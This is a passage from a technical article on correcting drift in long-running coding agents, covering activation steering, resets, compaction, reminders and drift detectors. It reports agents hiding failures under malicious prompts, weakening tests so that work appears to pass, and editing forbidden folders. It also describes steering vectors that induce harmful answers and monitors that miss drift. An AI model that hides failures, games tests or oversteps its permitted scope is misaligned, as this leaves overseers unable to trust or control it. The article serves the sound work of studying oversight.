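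A developer could try the same approach with the coding agent's rule about deletions. Comparing activations with and without the rule would give a vector, and the developer could train a detector on examples of approved and unapproved deletions. The vector might make the agent more likely to ask in general, but the agent would still need its context to include which two files the user had already agreed to delete, because the vector could not supply that information.

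## What does steering damage over a long run?

A steering vector that improves one reply can make later ones worse, because the steered reply stays in the context. The model reads it at every later step and may copy it. If steering makes the model slightly repetitive, the next reply starts from a slightly repetitive history, and the harness steers that reply too.

The key-value cache can also carry the effect of steering forward. When a developer steers one layer, the layers above it compute their keys and values from the altered activations, and the cache stores them. Later tokens are then steered directly and also attend to earlier steered tokens. Suppose, as a toy model, that each reply gets a direct push of 1 and inherits half of the previous reply's total shift. The shifts would be 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. If each reply inherited the whole shift, the total would grow without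 limit. A steering strength tuned on single replies could therefore be too high by the tenth turn.

Recomputing the cache with steering switched off would remove the stored shift but leave the text unchanged. In Beckmann and Butlin's experiment, editing the cache changed a model's character without changing the conversation, which suggests that the cache has an effect of its own. The multi-turn tests below don't separate the cache's effect from the text's.

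### Pushing every token, or only some

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering alone could restore good behaviour in models given a malicious system prompt. In the honesty test, the prompt told the model to hide a failure, such as missing a security hole in a code review. The affected user then asked about the failure. In the compassion test, the prompt told the model to be dismissive towards people in distress.

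They trained a simple classifier to separate the activations of good and bad replies. It supplied a direction v̂ of length one and a threshold m. If ρ is the projection of a token's activation h onto v̂, the three methods they compared are:

| Method | Change to the activation | Which tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed push | h ← h + αv | All |
| Move to a target | h ← h + (s − ρ)v̂ | Only those with ρ < m |
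| Mirror | h ← h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂ | Only those with ρ < m |

The vector v is v̂ multiplied by the difference between the average projections of good and bad replies. The target s is the average projection of good replies plus α standard deviations.

Suppose the threshold m is 4, the target s is 10, and three tokens have projections of 1, 3 and 7. A fixed push of 6 moves them to 7, 9 and 13, so the token that needed no correction ends up with the largest projection. The target method moves them to 10, 10 and 7, and the mirror method with α = 1 moves them to 7, 5 and 7. The target method moves even a token just below the threshold a long way, while the mirror method moves it only slightly.

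The next table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B at the best settings. A judge model scored honesty and compassion from 0 to 100. The last two columns show accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam on which the unsteered model scored 82.2%.

| Condition | Honesty | Compassion | MMLU with honesty steering | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt, no steering | 93 | 81 | – | – |
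| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 25 | – | – |
| Malicious prompt, fixed push | 75 | 78 | about 69% | about 75% |
| Malicious prompt, target | 77 | 75 | 65.8% | 78.3% |
| Malicious prompt, mirror | 62 | 71 | 78.9% | 82.1% |

The mirror method preserves ability better than a fixed push. Herbster and colleagues conclude the same of the threshold methods in general, but with honesty steering on Llama, the target method lost more on MMLU than the fixed push did. This happened because ordinary text, such as exam questions, often fell below the honesty threshold, so the method corrected tokens that needed no correction. A long-running agent mostly reads ordinary text, including source code and test logs, so a badly placed threshold could do damage at almost every step.

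The mirror method did the least damage but also restored the least honesty. On Qwen3.6-27B, it raised honesty from 31 to 54, compared with 80 for the fixed push and 94 for a good system prompt. All three methods did well on compassion in both models.

Steering worked much better when it also covered the system prompt and the user's message. When the researchers steered only the tokens Llama generated, honesty reached just 38 to 42. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to reply. If so, steering might also weaken a legitimate instruction that conflicts with the trait, though they didn't test this.

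### Repetition over five and ten turns

Herbster and colleagues then ran longer conversations with Llama, keeping the malicious prompt and the steering in place throughout. In 20 five-turn conversations, a simulated user asked about a different part of a hidden failure at each turn. In 40 ten-turn conversations, the simulated user was in emotional distress. The researchers counted how often the model reused sentences and four-word phrases from its earlier turns. Because both counts tend to rise during any conversation, they compared the steered runs with unsteered ones.

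All three methods kept honesty and compassion up throughout the conversation. They differed in repetition, which was highest with the fixed push and lowest with the mirror method in both tests. In the honesty test, the mirror method repeated itself about as much as an unsteered model with an honest prompt.

Repetition was worst in the compassion test. With the fixed push, the share of repeated four-word phrases within a single reply rose from about 4% to 18%, and the replies became less coherent over the ten turns. With the mirror method, repetition within replies stayed stable. In the honesty test, repetition stayed below 5% for all three methods, but those conversations were half as long.

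The fixed push held the activations at the steered layer far from their normal range throughout, but the distance did not keep growing. That fits how the cache works, because a change at one layer can reach the same layer at a later token only through the generated text. The shift could still have built up in the layers above, which this measurement didn't cover.

### Twenty turns with a saved cache

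In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test that kept the cache from one turn to the next. They steered Qwen3-8B to work a concept, such as islands or pharmaceutical regulation, into its replies over 20 turns, and ran 30 conversations for each method. The table compares the first three turns with the last three.

| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
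|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance steering (their method) | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Linear-AcT, which rescales and shifts activations | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |

Under contrastive activation addition, the standard difference-of-means steering method, replies collapsed into repetition loops, but the share that mentioned the target concept hardly changed. A monitor that checked only for the target behaviour would have missed this collapse.

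With the system prompt, by contrast, the model stayed fluent but increasingly ignored the concept, so the new method had overtaken prompting by the end. However, the nine-point lead comes from only 30 conversations and could be due to chance. The prompt was also a single short instruction given only once, so the test doesn't show that steering would beat repeated reminders.

Xenos and colleagues' method is still a fixed push on every token, but it uses a cleaner vector. An ordinary steering vector can pick up whatever else its examples have in common, such as their topic or writing style, and steering then adds that to every token as well. To avoid this, they measure how far the average activation for the target concept, μ_t, lies from the average across all the concepts, μ_G. They then keep only the part that lies along directions in which the target's examples vary more than the others':

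v = P(μ_t − μ_G)

where P is the projection that discards the rest.

They tested this by building vectors from examples, about 90% of which came from one topic. Without the projection, the vector pointed largely towards the topic (cosine similarity 0.85, where 1 means the same direction), and its overall steering score fell by 46%. With the projection, the similarity was 0.07 and the score fell by 12%. This contamination may partly explain why the 2024 study mentioned earlier found that a vector can work on some inputs and fail or reverse on others.

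Even the best method here lost 13 points in 20 turns, and a coding agent takes hundreds of steps. Xenos and colleagues suggest that longer conversations may need steering that weakens over time. None of these conversations involved tools. An agent caught in a repetition loop could run the same failing test again and again.

### Harm outside the target trait

Steering can also make a model unsafe. Training on insecure code can make a model misbehave in unrelated areas, and *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* captured this effect in a vector. The vector is the average difference between a model's activations before and after such training, recorded on the same prompts. The researchers then added it to the original model.

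In its original form, Qwen3.5-27B never gave a coherent, harmful answer to a harmful request. With the vector, it did so for 23% of the requests in one benchmark and 35% in another, compared with 20% and 29% for the model trained on insecure code. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rates rose from 2% and 4% to 58% and 62%. In some of the Qwen3.5-27B tests, steering only the prompt and the first three tokens of the reply was enough to increase harmful answers.

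In one series of tests, the rate rose from 0.3% at a steering strength of 1 to 37% at 2.5, then fell to zero at 5. At 5, the model was producing nonsense, and only 4 of its 313 replies were coherent enough to count. A developer who tunes steering by a safety score alone could therefore mistake an incoherent model for a safe one.

The danger depends on where the vector comes from. Vectors from models trained on secure code caused no comparable increase, so this experiment gives no reason to expect one from an honesty vector. But the paper cites another 2026 study in which vectors built for harmless purposes, such as producing JSON, made jailbreaks more successful. Both benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so the results are weaker evidence of whether a steered agent would misbehave unprompted.

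Correcting one trait may also leave others damaged. Herbster and colleagues trained a copy of Llama on risky financial advice, which made 40.7% of its answers to general questions misaligned, up from zero. Steering it towards honesty raised its score on MASK, an honesty benchmark, from 46% to at least 75%, above the original model's 56%. But more than 20% of its answers were still misaligned, which a monitor that tracked only honesty would have missed.

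### Traits that barely respond

Steering may not strengthen the trait a job requires. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) built persona vectors for 53 traits and tried to strengthen each one in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait steerable if it was not already strong and the vector raised its score by about 10 points or more out of 100. Only 28 traits met this standard in Qwen3 and 18 in gpt-oss.

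None of the nine traits most relevant to agents, such as being goal-oriented, ethical, collaborative and aware of context, did so in either model. They started with high scores, and the strongest steering raised them by an average of 3.8 points in Qwen3 and 2.4 in gpt-oss. The largest gains came from traits such as exaggeration, flattery and making things up. Feng and colleagues found the same imbalance between dependability and carelessness.

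The models had not drifted before the test, and their scores started high with little room to rise, so the test doesn't show whether a vector could restore an agent's focus on its goal six hours into a run. The models also only described, in a single reply, how they would handle a task, and gpt-oss judged all the answers, including its own.

Combining steering vectors can also weaken their effects. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3 towards two traits at once, using all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. In 40 pairs, both traits were more than 20 points weaker than when steered separately. In another 67, one trait stayed strong while the other fell by more than 20 points. A developer who wants an agent to be honest, cautious and concise can't assume that three vectors will work together because each works separately.

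A model's reasoning can also counteract steering. Gpt-oss would not produce the examples needed for an "evil" vector, so the researchers took one from a version with weakened safety training. Steering the original model with this vector often made its replies evil, though in some cases its written reasoning returned to its safety policy before it answered. That was desirable in this experiment, but reasoning might equally override steering meant to correct an agent.

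### Is prompting simply better?

Herbster and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that favour other methods over steering. One, which introduced the benchmark AxBench, found that simple prompts controlled a model better than steering did. The other found that steering improved honesty only slightly and that fine-tuning improved it more. Prompting is also much easier to use than steering.

AxBench scores a model from 0 to 2 on how well it includes a given concept in its reply while still answering the question fluently. According to *DIAL*, an ordinary difference-of-means vector scored 0.32 with Gemma-2-9B, while prompting scored 1.05. Newer steering methods have nearly closed that gap. DIAL's method scored 1.06, or 1.20 when combined with a prompt. Prompting still beat Xenos and colleagues' method on this benchmark, for example by 0.97 to 0.78 with Llama-3.1-8B.

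For broader traits, steering worked better than prompting. The same Llama model scored 80 out of 100 for truthful and informative answers when steered and 59 when prompted. Steering also beat prompting on personality and emotion in all three models tested. But the researchers tuned the steering separately for each trait and picked its strength using the test results, while the prompt was a short, general instruction. A carefully written prompt might have done better.

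Herbster and colleagues blame the earlier results on poor training examples and layer choice. With their own examples, steering reduced dishonest answers on MASK by up to 60%, compared with 15% in the earlier honesty study. However, their MASK test compared steered models only with unsteered ones. In their main experiment, a good system prompt produced more honest and compassionate replies than any steering method. In that setting, steering is most useful when a developer can't trust the prompt.

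They also tested steering in Among Us, a game in which two impostors win by deceiving the other players. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to honesty alone because, they say, neither method measurably reduced ability. But the target method had lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points, so the impostors steered that way may simply have played worse, which makes the mirror method's result more convincing.

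The evidence from working agents is also mixed. Yang and colleagues found that constant steering kept software agents in their roles better than fine-tuning did, but Ding and colleagues found that a short reminder corrected coding models' manner better than steering along the Assistant Axis did.

### Can steering hold a specific rule?

Honesty and compassion affect almost every sentence of a reply, but a rule such as "never touch the payments folder" applies only to certain actions on certain files. If a developer built a vector for this rule, nearly all the examples would involve payments, so the vector might encode that topic along with the instruction to stay away. Adding the vector at every token could make the agent more cautious everywhere, or make it bring up payments while editing the search page.

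DIAL takes a more flexible approach. A small added network, the adapter, receives the text of an instruction and computes a different push for each token. The model itself never sees the instruction in its context. In training, the adapter learns to reproduce the effect of having the instruction in the prompt, at a chosen strength α:

π_α ∝ π_base^(1−α) × π_prompted^α

π_base is the model's next-token probabilities without the instruction, and π_prompted is the same probabilities with it. When α is 1, the target is the ordinary prompted model, and a higher α exaggerates the instruction's effect.

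The researchers tested this on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a required format or a banned word. The table shows the share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction, with each method set to its best strength.

| Model | No instruction | Steering only | Instruction in the prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.6% | 53.8% | 72.8% | 77.4% |
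| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.2% | 50.5% | 72.3% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 47.5% | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.0% | 43.3% | 61.7% | 68.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 8.5% | 42.3% | 53.4% | 67.5% |

Steering can therefore produce much of the effect of a specific instruction. In these models, it achieved 59% to 75% of the improvement that came from putting the instruction in the prompt. But this was probably a favourable test, because the adapter's training covered all 25 types of instruction in IFEval. This method also requires the text of the rule, and a harness that still has the text could put it back in the context, which worked better in every model.

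Using both methods helped every model in the table except Qwen. At the highest strength, Qwen got better at instructions about particular words or positions but worse at those about the whole reply, such as its length or format.

Another approach keeps the instruction in the context and makes the model attend to it more. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, multiply the cached keys of the instruction's tokens by 100. Their system accepts the steered model's top token only if the unsteered model gave that token at least half the probability of its own top token. Otherwise, the system halves the number of steered layers and tries again. If no attempt passes, it uses the unsteered prediction.

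This check prevents much of the damage that earlier attention methods caused. Kang and Kim gave Llama-3.1-8B maths problems with strict formatting rules. PASTA, an older method, raised correct formatting from 79% to 99% but lowered correct answers from 83% to 63%. Their own method reached 99% for formatting and 87% for answers. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt did equally well on this test. But on IFEval, their method raised the share of prompts where the model followed every instruction from 73.5% to 78.8%, while worked examples reached 74.8%.

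For the payments rule, boosting attention is more promising than a fixed vector because the model can still read exactly which folder is off limits. But someone has to mark the rule for boosting, and the rule has to survive any compaction. The check will also reject the correction if the agent has drifted so far that it is almost certain to open a payments file, because the unsteered model will then give every alternative less than half the probability of opening the file.

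None of these experiments tested a ban on using a tool in a certain way, where a small failure rate matters more than it does in a formatting test. A hook can already block edits to the payments folder, so steering would be more useful for rules that a program can't check, such as a requirement to report failures honestly.

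## When should an agent be reset, and when corrected as it runs?

The choice of remedy depends first on where the cause of the drift is. Clearing the context does not remove a false note from persistent memory, and a reminder cannot undo a bad edit. The table compares the main remedies for an agent partway through a long job.

| Remedy | What it keeps | What it loses | Causes of drift it reaches | Running cost | Access needed |
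|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | System prompt and recent messages | The oldest or bulkiest text, including the opening rules unless the harness exempts them | Large amounts of old text, misleading tool results | Very low, plus some rereading | Harness |
| Reset with handoff | System prompt, first message, files, saved notes and the handoff | The rest of the context, including unrecorded reasons and approvals | Copied mistakes, premature answers, old text | Rereading after each reset, partly offset by shorter requests | Harness |
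| Compaction | System prompt, a summary and usually some recent messages | Most details, and often the user's rules | Large amounts of old text, some copied mistakes | One summary per compaction | Harness, or a provider's setting |
| Reminders | The whole context | Nothing | Rules that have lost force or dropped out of the context | A few tokens each, or far more if a second model writes them | Ability to add a message |
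| Memory wiping | Running context and files | All saved notes, true and false | False, outdated or distracting notes | None, until the agent has to relearn something | Memory store |
| Steering | All the text | Some fluency or ability, if the push is too strong | General traits, and the force of some instructions | Little extra computation, but a lot of preparation | The model's activations |

None of these remedies repairs files or changes the model's weights.

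Compaction can lose the state of the work as well as the rules. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took runs in which an agent had succeeded, compacted the context partway through, and had a model finish the task. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 68.5% accuracy, and the average was 56.7%. Some of the failures might have happened even with the full history, since agents don't succeed every time.

An agent's memory needs to be handled separately because it can sustain drift even after other parts of the agent are corrected. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a preliminary run in which restoring an agent's original prompt but keeping its memory left almost as much drift as before. The paper proposes a larger experiment that also clears the memory, to test whether the memory was responsible.

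### Studies that compare remedies on the same task

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) come close to directly comparing resetting with correcting in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*. They ran three models on 100 software-repair tasks, five times each, with at most 100 steps per run. A small monitoring model read the task and the last eight steps, and stopped runs it predicted would fail.

The harness then started again in one of two ways. A cold restart discarded both the context and the edits. The other kind discarded the context but let the new session inspect, apply or ignore the old edits. For comparison, the researchers tested an existing correction method, in which Claude Sonnet 4 watched the run and sent the agent feedback. The table shows the share of tasks solved, with the monitor set to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded.

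| Model | Left alone | Corrected during the run | Cold restart | Restart with edits offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | 52.4% | 49.8% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | 63.4% | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Gemma4-31B | 62.2% | 63.0% | 63.6% | 65.2% |

Correction worked as well as restarting for the weakest model but made Qwen3.6-27B perform worse. Wang, Lyu and colleagues think that feedback disrupts a capable model's reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, may also have been no better at these tasks than the agent it was advising. The restarted runs also had a fresh budget, and restarting with edits used 44% more tokens than leaving Qwen3.6-27B alone, so part of the gain came from extra work. The study scored repaired faults, so its results can't establish which method would keep an agent out of a forbidden folder.

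For runs that last hours, the best comparison is between resets and compaction. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had agents rebuild three programs from their documentation and a working copy. After 8 to 12 hours, when progress had slowed, the work continued from the same code in two ways. One agent resumed its old session with automatic compaction, and the other started a new session with an empty context every three hours. Both agents received a message to continue whenever they stopped.

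The fresh sessions were ahead over the first hour in all six combinations of program and model, but they finished clearly ahead in only one. In that case, the resumed agent spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes, and was passing no more tests six hours later. The fresh sessions read the same kind of notes along with the manual, checked a wider range of features, and gained 10 to 20 tests within half an hour. This supports resetting an agent that is stuck on one line of work, but gives little reason to reset one that is still making progress.

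In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026), a hard reset reduced the average drift score by 33%, a sliding window by 11% and the best hybrid method by 47%. Each figure is based on nine trials. The paper has withdrawn its figures on how much useful work each method preserved. Those figures matter because a method could easily score better on drift by discarding more work.

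Resetting the context did not help in a test reported in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026). When an agent made three invalid tool calls in a row, the harness cleared the conversation, kept the edited files, and supplied the original task with a short list of changes. None of the 20 runs with this reset rule succeeded, compared with one of 20 without it, and the average cost rose by 57%. The resets eliminated the invalid-call failures, but the agents ran out of steps instead. The four tasks may have been too hard for the model in any context. Another possible reason is that the new session had to start from the old edits, whereas Wang, Lyu and colleagues let the new session ignore them.

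A fourth arrangement resets the work but keeps the conversation. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) cleared the variables and intermediate results that data-analysis agents had built up. This slightly helped agents that had been doing badly or moderately well, but substantially hurt those that had been doing well. Some of the pattern could be chance, because an unusually bad first result tends to be followed by a better one. Still, the harm to strong runs fits the other evidence that resets do harm when the work is going well.

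### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows why resets can beat reminders for one kind of drift and lose to them for another. Suppose that drift moves a fixed share of the way towards its settling level at every turn:

D(t+1) = D(t) + k(L − D(t))

Here D is the amount of drift, L the level at which it settles and k the share of the remaining gap that closes each turn. If a reset returns drift to a starting value s every N turns, the average over each cycle is

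L − (L − s) × [1 − (1 − k)^N] / (Nk)

where the reset turn counts as the first of the N. The settling levels here are 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them, the estimates that Dongre and colleagues obtained for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The reset interval of 20 turns and the two speeds are invented.

| Share of the gap that closes each turn | Reminders only | Resets to 0 | Resets to 10 | Resets to 0, plus reminders |
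|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.6 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| 5% | 17.6 | 7.3 | 13.7 | 6.3 |

When drift closes half the gap to its old level each turn, it is 87.5% of the way back three turns after a reset. The agent spends most of the cycle near the old level, so reminders do slightly better. When drift closes 5% of the gap each turn, it reaches only 13.1 by the next reset, and resets do far better. The two methods tie when about 36% of the gap closes each turn.

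In the third column of results, the handoff carries half the drift into the new context. When drift is slow, this nearly doubles the average, from 7.3 to 13.7. If the handoff started each cycle above about 16, resets would be worse than reminders even when drift is slow. *SWE-Residual* (2026) suggests that a bad starting point is a realistic worry. Five frontier agents had success rates 19 to 52 percentage points lower when they continued other agents' work than when they started the same tasks afresh.

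More frequent resets can make up for faster drift. If half the gap closes each turn, resetting every five turns instead of every 20 would lower the average from 18.4 to 12.5, but an agent that restarts that often gets little done.

Real drift probably happens at both speeds. The slope that Dongre and colleagues fitted for this model implies that drift settles almost at once, which would favour reminders, but their test lasted only eight turns. One model in Ding and colleagues' coding sessions had drifted by step 25, while some errors in Serval's record-keeping task became more common only over hundreds of steps.

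The model's largest omission is the work lost at each reset. If an agent spends five of a new session's 20 turns rereading files, it uses a quarter of the session to recover what it already knew. *T1* (2026) reports an accidental example from a training run, in which a configuration error made 98.3% of full summaries fail and left the agents with only a short fragment of their history. They repeated finished work, and their average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

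How much an agent loses in a reset depends on when it happens. Ding and colleagues found that models filled in their next tool call more accurately after a real history than after one from an unrelated task. This advantage came from steps that continued the same task and almost disappeared when the task had changed. The advantage was small and depended partly on how the researchers scored missing calls, but it is a reason to reset between tasks rather than in the middle of one.

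The model also doesn't account for a rule being deleted outright, which causes sudden drift rather than a gradual approach to a level. The agent follows "ask before deleting" until a compaction drops the sentence. After that, a reset or a reminder helps only if it restores the rule.

Finally, an average hides the difference between many small departures and one serious one. Sixty slightly careless edits may matter less than one deleted database, and a reset that returns the score to zero doesn't restore the database.

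### Fixed schedules

Engineers faced a similar choice with ordinary software long before language models. Programs that run for months can build up internal errors until they slow down or crash. In *Software rejuvenation* (1995), Huang, Kintala and colleagues proposed stopping such a program in an orderly way and restarting it from a clean internal state before it failed. For a server, they recommended doing this when it was least busy.

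Later work calculated when to restart. Dohi, in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, extended Huang and colleagues' model and derived the schedule with the lowest expected cost per unit of time. In a simple version of this calculation, a planned restart costs c and a failure costs a larger amount, C. If F(T) is the chance of failing within T hours of a restart, and M(T) is the average time until the next restart or failure, the cost per hour is

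[c(1 − F(T)) + C × F(T)] / M(T)

Suppose a planned reset of the coding agent takes 10 minutes, and repairing an episode of drift takes two hours. Suppose too that the chance of drift is 2% in the first hour after a reset, 4% in the second, 6% in the third and so on. Resets and repairs then take about 7.8 minutes per hour of work if the agent is reset every three hours, compared with 12.2 for hourly resets and 9.2 for resets every six hours. If the chance of drift stays at 5% an hour however long the agent has been running, planned resets only add to the lost time.

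Resetting on a fixed schedule makes sense only if the risk rises with time since the last reset. The calculation also assumes that someone notices the drift within the hour. Drift can be harder to notice than a server crash, because a coding agent that has weakened three tests may appear to be working better than before.

A restart schedule that suits one model can sharply lower another's success rate. Jain and Vedam gave coding agents 30 model calls per task and used the recorded runs to calculate the effect of a cold restart after 16 calls. On seven tasks, the restart would have raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate from 82.9% to 85.1% and cut DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 68.6% to 26.3%. DeepSeek often needed more than 16 calls to finish, so the restart would have discarded runs that were about to succeed. Luna's gain came from a single failed attempt and vanished when the researchers added 12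 more tasks.

Resets at fixed intervals can also interrupt the work at a bad moment. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* objects that compaction at regular intervals may summarise the history in the middle of a subtask. But waiting until the context is nearly full lets old errors influence the agent for many more steps. As with servers, the best time for a planned reset is a quiet one, such as just after the agent has finished and saved a module.

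Planned restarts, which prevent failures, can also be combined with checkpoints, which let a program return to an earlier state after a failure. Garg, Huang and colleagues did this in *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation*. For the coding agent, version control supplies the checkpoints.

### Triggers and detectors

A trigger resets or corrects an agent when there are signs of a problem. In the older literature, *A comprehensive model for software rejuvenation* uses measurements of a Unix system's workload and resource use to help decide when to restart it. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes graded triggers for teams of language-model agents. Its harness clears the context of agents whose stability scores have fallen, or shows an agent more examples of its early behaviour as its drift score rises. The paper tests these ideas on simulated workflows, so its results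 can't establish how real agents would respond.

The most reliable triggers are events the harness can observe directly, such as an edit to a forbidden folder or a tool call that fails three times in a row. Less obvious drift requires a detector.

In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) built an early detector that compares a model's activations before and after it reads an outside text to tell whether the text has diverted the model from the user's task. The method worked on six models, and on new tasks and attacks without further training. However, it is designed to detect a sudden change caused by instructions hidden in a document. An agent that slowly comes to treat passing tests as its only goal might never show such a change.

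Later detectors cover other causes. Yang and colleagues' detector for agents that overstep their role also reads activations. *DriftGuard* (2026) looks for harmful memories by neutralising a stored note and checking whether the agent then picks a different tool, fills in different arguments or avoids a violation. If it does, the note was probably a cause. This test could have identified the coding agent's false note about deletions without a memory wipe.

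Accuracy alone doesn't determine whether acting on a detector helps. Jain and Vedam give the change in the success rate when an alarm triggers a cold restart:

G = (1 − q)τp − qφ(1 − p)

Here q is the chance that the current run would succeed if left alone, and p is the chance that a new attempt would succeed with the remaining budget. The detector catches a share τ of failing runs and wrongly stops a share φ of successful ones. Suppose q is 50%, τ is 90% and φ is 10%. Restarting on every alarm then raises the success rate by 35 percentage points if a new attempt would succeed 80% of the time, but lowers it by five points if a new attempt would never succeed.

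Wang, Lyu and colleagues' results show that false alarms can cancel out nearly all the benefit of resets. With Qwen3.6-27B, their monitor stopped 194 of 500 runs, including 80 that would have succeeded. After cold restarts, 22 of those 80 failed and 23 of the other 114 succeeded, a net gain of one. When the harness offered the restarted agent the edits from the stopped run, only seven of the 80 failed and 33 of the 114 succeeded, a net gain of 26. Part of this improvement came from waiting until the agent had finished a set of edits before stopping it.

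Detectors may also be much worse at judging a particular run than their overall accuracy suggests. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 recorded coding runs. They tested several kinds of detector, including one adapted from Wang, Lyu and colleagues' monitor, on pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same task. After 20,000 tokens, the detectors ranked the successful attempt higher only about half the time, about as often as chance would. They had mostly learned which tasks were hard.

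Srinivasan and colleagues then replayed the runs with a shared limit of 75,000 tokens for the original attempt and any replacement. Restarting the lowest-scoring half of the runs solved five to eight percentage points fewer tasks than leaving every run alone. Across all their settings, continuing did better in 216 of 224 comparisons. Restarting with edits did bring gains, but those restarts had a fresh budget and access to the old work. Together, the studies are much stronger evidence against early cold restarts than against later resets that preserve useful files.

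Long runs make false alarms harder to avoid. A detector that was wrong on 1% of checks would raise about six false alarms over the coding agent's 640 steps if the agent never drifted. Requiring several warnings in a row reduces false alarms but delays the response.

The monitor can also miss drift. Even at the loose setting that produced those 80 false alarms, it missed 32% of failing runs. It was also trained to predict whether the agent would repair a fault, so it would count a run as a success even if the agent fixed the fault by editing the payments folder. A detector needs examples of the drift it is meant to find, and few or none exist for side constraints specific to one job.

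### A combined design for the coding agent

If the coding agent's user accesses the model through an ordinary API, they can't use steering or activation-based detectors. A reasonable design would then have six parts.

1. The harness blocks edits to the payments folder, cuts off internet access and holds every deletion until the user approves it. Instructions alone are not enough, as the inbox experiment showed. Deciding which commands count as deletions is a matter of judgement, since a script can delete files too.

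2. The harness pins the user's first message and any later rules, and restores them after every compaction or reset. Chen's tests give this part the best experimental support, though the tasks were short. Only the user can remove a rule from the list.

3. The harness adds a one-line reminder before risky steps, such as changing a test. Serval's experiments favour short, specific reminders, and Bui warns that a model learns to ignore one that appears at every step. The choice of events is judgement. The wording may matter less than it seems, since Ding and colleagues found that an unrelated exchange of the same form restored compliance with format instructions just as well as their reminder did.

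4. A separate evaluator checks each finished module, using the user's message, a list of changed files and the original tests. The support for this comes from Anthropic's engineering reports, not from controlled tests.

5. The harness resets the context if the evaluator rejects the same work twice, or at the first break between modules after three hours. Lyu and colleagues found that fresh sessions every three hours helped a stuck agent, but they tested no other interval. The limit of two rejections borrows Anthropic's advice to users, which came without figures.

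6. The new session receives the pinned messages, the latest test results, a list of failed approaches and the option of using the unfinished edits. Wang, Lyu and colleagues' results support making those edits optional. They deliberately left out written summaries of the failed run, which they found could lock the new session into the same faulty reasoning, so the list should state what failed and omit the argument for trying it. It is a guess that this would carry over from single repairs to 60 connected modules.

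How to combine these parts is also a matter of judgement, but it seems sensible to start with the measures that do the least harm if used by mistake. On weak signs of drift, the harness should add a reminder or call the evaluator early, since a false alarm wastes little. It should reset the context only when the evaluator confirms a problem, and revert only the edits that the evaluator can identify as wrong. If the same problem returns after a reset, the harness should stop and ask the user, because the cause is probably in a file, a saved note or the model itself.
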